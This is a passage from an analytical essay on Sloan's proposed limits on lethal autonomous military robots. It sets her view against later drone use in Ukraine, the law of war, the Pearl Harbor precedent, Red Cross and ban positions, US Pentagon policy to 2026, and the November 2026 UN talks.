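*Multi-drone control* (2026), from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, describes a similar system for cargo. An operator marks an area on a map, the drones fly there by themselves, and the operator takes manual control only in the final minutes. One battalion doubled its deliveries within a month. In Sloan's terms, these operators are on the loop for the journey and in the loop at the end. The method avoids much of the difficulty Singer reported, because nobody has to fly two drones at once, but it would fail if all five drones ran into trouble at the same time.

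The word "mothership" now usually means a robot that carries or supports smaller ones, a slightly different meaning from Sloan's. The Snake Island Institute describes a Russian ground robot, unveiled in 2025, that carries several small attack drones and can wait in ambush until an operator launches them. Euromaidan Press (July 2026) reported that a Ukrainian bomber drone had flown an explosive ground robot into action, days after Ukrainian forces landed robots without soldiers on an enemy shore.

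Ukraine also made its unmanned forces a separate branch of the military in 2024, in line with the lesson of Sloan's tank example. PBS's *Ukraine's drone chief says push to cripple Russia in Crimea* describes a campaign in which drone crews destroy air defences on the peninsula so that other drones can get through. The plan is built around drones but does not require them to be very autonomous.

### Drones against drones

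Sloan wrote in 2015 that remotely controlled robots had not yet fought each other, and thought armed forces had the most doctrinal work to do on this kind of combat. A drone had already fought a crewed aircraft in December 2002, when an Iraqi MiG-25 shot down a Predator that had fired a missile at it. In Ukraine, small drones were ramming each other by late 2022, and by 2025 Ukrainian crews were using cheap interceptor drones against Russian attack drones.

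Sloan imagined air battles between armed drones like the Reaper. Most of the fighting has instead been between an interceptor and a drone that is scouting or flying towards a target and does not fight back. Pilots can still do much of the intercepting because many attack drones are slow. Faster attackers and larger raids would strain the pilots, so commanders are likely to accept more automation in interceptors. A mistake would often mean losing only a drone, provided no crewed aircraft were nearby.

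## Which lethal robots Sloan would allow, and the later debate

Sloan's advice on a robot depends on whether it can kill and how closely a human controls it. In the companion chapter for Braun and colleagues, she wants the United States and its allies to pursue all kinds of nonlethal robots, even fully autonomous ones, and to pursue remotely controlled lethal robots "in all dimensions of warfare". She would limit lethal robots with more autonomy to places where they will probably meet only other machines, which she thinks is more likely at sea or in the air than on land. She considers them poorly suited to special operations and irregular war, where it is often hard to tell fighters from civilians.

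The case for nonlethal robots is mostly practical. A fleet of surveillance drones could watch territorial waters constantly, whereas patrol aircraft pass over only now and then. Drones could also monitor the fighting in a civil war, or track refugees for aid agencies, where a government would hesitate to send troops.

Limiting robots to "nonlethal" roles restricts them less than it seems to, though. Sloan describes drones that pass targeting information to crewed fighters, which then carry out the strike. If an unarmed drone chose for itself what to report, it could largely determine whom the pilot attacked. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, treating a kill chain (the steps from finding a target to striking it) as a weapon system in its own right would require a new official definition.

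### Law, ethics and the advantages of machines

Sloan objects on legal grounds that machines cannot yet meet the requirements of discrimination and proportionality, and may never do so. Discrimination is the duty to distinguish military targets from civilians and civilian objects. Proportionality forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the expected military advantage.

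Proportionality looks like the harder of the two for a machine. Suppose an ammunition truck is parked beside a block of flats. A commander has to estimate how many people are inside, how much the ammunition matters to the battle, and whether the likely deaths would be excessive. Sensors can help with the first estimate, but the second depends on the commander's plans, and the comparison is a matter of judgement. AI has become much better at interpreting images and context since 2015, so Sloan's "may never" is harder to defend now. But recognising a tank is still much easier than working out whether a man with a rifle is a fighter or a farmer, and the enemy will try to fool the machine.

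The legal objection also supports a weaker conclusion than Sloan draws from it. The 2023 version of the US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires the people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons to do so "with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war". If the duty falls on people, a commander might lawfully use a weapon that cannot recognise civilians in a place where there are none. The weapon would still need to spare soldiers who were wounded or surrendering, which is difficult, but the law does not forbid machines to attack soldiers as such.

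Sloan needs her ethical objection to rule that out. She writes in the chapter that it is uncertain whether it could ever be ethical for even a very smart robot to kill a person, but she does not develop the point. Opponents of autonomous weapons usually argue that a machine cannot appreciate what it means to take a life, so leaving the decision to it fails to respect the victim's dignity. A shell cannot appreciate this either, but a person decides where to aim it. A landmine is a closer comparison, because whoever laid it did not choose the particular person who steps on it. Anyone who thinks some uses of mines are acceptable will find it hard to argue that machine killing is always wrong.

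Sloan also grants that machines have moral advantages over human soldiers. Robots do not rape, take revenge on civilians or "panic in the heat of battle", and they have no need to shoot first to protect themselves. But a remote operator has some of these advantages too because, as Sloan points out, someone flying a drone from a distance is not caught up in the rush of combat. The comparison therefore supports remote control more than full autonomy. A robot would also lack the guilt or pity that might lead a soldier to refuse an unlawful order, and one software error could affect every robot of the same model.

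### Can machines fight only machines?

Sloan's machine-only rule is hard to reconcile with her own categories. Armed forces routinely fire cruise missiles, which she counts as semi-autonomous, at buildings with people inside. Read literally, her rule would forbid this, though she probably did not intend it to. Elsewhere, she requires a person to approve each attack by a semi-autonomous robot. That person can judge discrimination and proportionality, so there is less reason to keep the robot from attacking people. The rule makes most sense for weapons that attack without anyone approving the particular target.

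There are also more people at sea and in the air than the rule implies. A destroyer may carry about 300 people, and fishing boats and airliners use the same waters and airspace. The aircraft in the Patriot and *Vincennes* disasters all had people on board. Sloan's own example of acceptable machine-on-machine combat is "semi-autonomous anti-ship missiles striking an incoming missile". She presumably means missiles that defend a ship, because anti-ship missiles normally attack ships, which usually have crews.

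Sloan also does not say how likely it must be that a weapon will meet only machines. Suppose 99 per cent of the craft in an area are unmanned, and a weapon attacks 100 of them at random. The chance that it hits at least one crewed craft is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. The weapon would therefore have to recognise whether anyone was on board, which is itself a problem of discrimination. This is easiest with missiles, which are too fast and too small to have a crew, and harder with boats and aircraft that can operate with or without one.

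Sloan worries that soldiers on land will want autonomous robots for defensive cover, and that these may mistake people for robots because robots are becoming "increasingly lifelike". A more ordinary problem is that soldiers ride in vehicles, walk beside them and repair them, so a weapon could correctly identify an enemy ground robot and still kill the people changing its battery.

### The lesson of Pearl Harbor

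Sloan ends the chapter by suggesting that these limits may not last. Because autonomous weapons would not cause the superfluous suffering of chemical weapons or the mass destruction of nuclear ones, she considers the case against them "grounded more in ethical than physical concerns", and expects their acceptability to change with the ethical environment. Her example is America's prohibition on unrestricted submarine warfare, in which submarines sink merchant ships without warning. The United States reversed the prohibition "within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor". The book's editors describe her prediction as "potentially contrarian".

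Agreements that the United States joined in the 1930s also made it generally illegal for a submarine to sink a merchant ship before its passengers and crew were safe. German attacks on shipping had helped bring the country into the First World War. Even so, on 7 December 1941 the US Navy ordered unrestricted air and submarine warfare against Japan.

But the naval historian Joel Holwitt argues in *Execute against Japan* (2009) that American naval planners had settled on the policy before the attack on Pearl Harbor. Japan depended on imports by sea, and the Navy already had the submarines. The attack removed the political obstacle to the plan.

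The same war provides a counterexample, because the shock that ended one restraint did not end another. The United States had chemical weapons and had not ratified the 1925 treaty against using them, but it did not use them against Japan, even in the deadly island battles of 1944 and 1945. In 1943 President Franklin Roosevelt promised not to use gas unless the enemy used it first. Fear of retaliation and doubts about the usefulness of gas probably mattered as much as ethics.

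In 1995, states also banned a weapon before it came into wide use, when they adopted a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons that prohibits lasers designed to blind people permanently. Armies have not made such lasers a normal weapon since. This shows that an early ban can last, but two differences weaken it as an objection to Sloan. Blinding is a physical injury, which is the kind of ground for a ban that she says autonomous weapons lack. Armies also gave up little by forgoing blinding lasers, whereas autonomy is useful for many more purposes.

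More recent events support Sloan's argument. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, because they felt threatened by Russia. They did so more than three years after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and most members stayed, so the change was slower and more limited than the one in 1941.

One case cannot support a general forecast that ethical limits will collapse in war, but these examples suggest that a limit is most at risk when the weapon is very useful and already in service. Autonomous weapons could easily meet both conditions, since a software change may be enough to let a remotely controlled drone choose its own targets. This is a reason to control development and testing as well as use. Sloan advises policymakers only to consider what might change opinion and "be ready to respond", which could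 mean preparing either to defend the limit or to abandon it.

### A ban, new rules or existing law

There is little evidence of how later writers have used Sloan's article. Two articles that might have cited it, one in *Global Society* in 2023 and one in the *Journal of Strategic Studies* in 2024, do not include it in their reference lists. Two articles are too few to judge its influence, and similarities between Sloan's views and later proposals would not prove influence either.

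Supporters of a comprehensive ban want states to stop developing, producing and using weapons that attack without meaningful human control. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots took this position when it began in 2013. Its supporters argue that a clear prohibition is easier to defend than a set of exceptions, and that waiting until many states own the weapons would be too late. The campaign has since moved closer to the Red Cross's position, which is to prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others.

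In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects their users cannot adequately understand or predict, and on any that target people. It would allow others only under human supervision and with limits on the kinds of target and on where and for how long the weapons operate. It worries mainly that the user of an autonomous weapon does not choose the specific target or know exactly when and where the attack will happen.

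The United States and Russia have argued that existing law is enough, since it already forbids indiscriminate and disproportionate attacks with any weapon. American diplomats have added that autonomy could make attacks more precise and so protect civilians, a point close to one Sloan grants. But states can agree on the legal principles and still disagree about how much human control those principles require.

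Applied to three weapons, the positions come out roughly like this:

| | Ship's gun that fires at missiles | Missile that searches for radars | Drone that hunts soldiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sloan | Allowed | Rarely allowed, since radars usually have crews | Not allowed |
| Comprehensive ban | Usually exempt as a defence | Probably banned | Banned |
| Red Cross | Allowed with limits | Allowed with limits | Banned |
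| Existing law | Allowed | Allowed if the commander can use it lawfully | Allowed if the commander can use it lawfully |

Sloan's position is closest to that of the Red Cross, but she is stricter about crewed equipment. Her rule forbids an autonomous attack on a tank that is likely to have a crew, while the Red Cross rule against targeting people leaves some room for one. She also advises Western governments rather than proposing a treaty. The Red Cross limits on area and time would improve her rule, because it is much easier to be confident that a small patch of sea will hold no people for ten minutes than that a large one will hold none for a week.

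### American policy since 2023

The United States has not adopted Sloan's rule. When the Pentagon revised its directive in January 2023, Michael Horowitz, who then ran its Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, called the revision "not a major policy change". He added, as Breaking Defense reported, that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". A drone that hunts soldiers would therefore need senior approval, but the directive does not ban it.

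Certain officials can also waive that approval in cases of "urgent military need", an exception that Human Rights Watch criticises. The exception was already in the 2012 version, so the United States could relax its procedure quickly in an emergency when Sloan wrote. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson reportedly said that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review.

The US government reopened the policy without an attack like Pearl Harbor. A former Pentagon official whose office drafted the 2023 revision writes in War on the Rocks that jamming in Ukraine had shown why armed forces need AI-enabled weapons. In a memorandum on 5 June 2026, the president told the defence secretary to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that.

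Gallego (2026), a US senator from Arizona, objected a week later that a rushed revision could weaken testing and human judgement. In his letter to the defence secretary, he appealed largely to military self-interest. A faulty weapon might kill American troops, or kill civilians in an allied country that then closed its bases to US forces. An adversary might also trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident. These arguments may remain more persuasive in a crisis than Sloan's ethical objection, because commanders worry about friendly fire even when under attack.

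Congress was considering its own rules. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Senate draft was more detailed than the House version, which left more to the Pentagon, and that it was uncertain whether the new rules would pass. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes how the fairly obscure directive had become central to an argument in Washington over whether the government has adequate safeguards for AI-assisted bombing.

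The deadline for the update fell in early September. In July, Tan (2026) had argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for adjusting the definitions but keeping their basic structure. As of early December, the 2023 text appears to be the latest published version.

On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the Pentagon's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. The command is due to begin operating on 1 October 2027, according to a memo of 30 November (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). This is in line with Sloan's call for armed forces to reorganise around robots, but it does not settle which robots may kill without a human decision.

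### The UN talks

The Geneva talks had just begun when Sloan wrote, and they reached a review conference in November 2026. By the middle of the week, 98 states supported binding rules, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. A clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a protocol by 2028.

The conference works by consensus, so any state can block a decision. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how delegates weakened the text overnight, hoping to win over both countries. Russia reportedly objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were removed. Løvold says the United States also gradually weakened the text, but gives more detail about Russia's objections on the last night.

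On 21 November the states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", but did not settle whether it would be legally binding. The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) reports that 128 states took part and that drafting is to take place over the next two years.

Supporters of binding rules could negotiate elsewhere, as governments did for the treaties against anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. A majority could then adopt a text that Russia and the United States opposed. But neither country joined the earlier treaties, and a new one would not bind them unless they joined.
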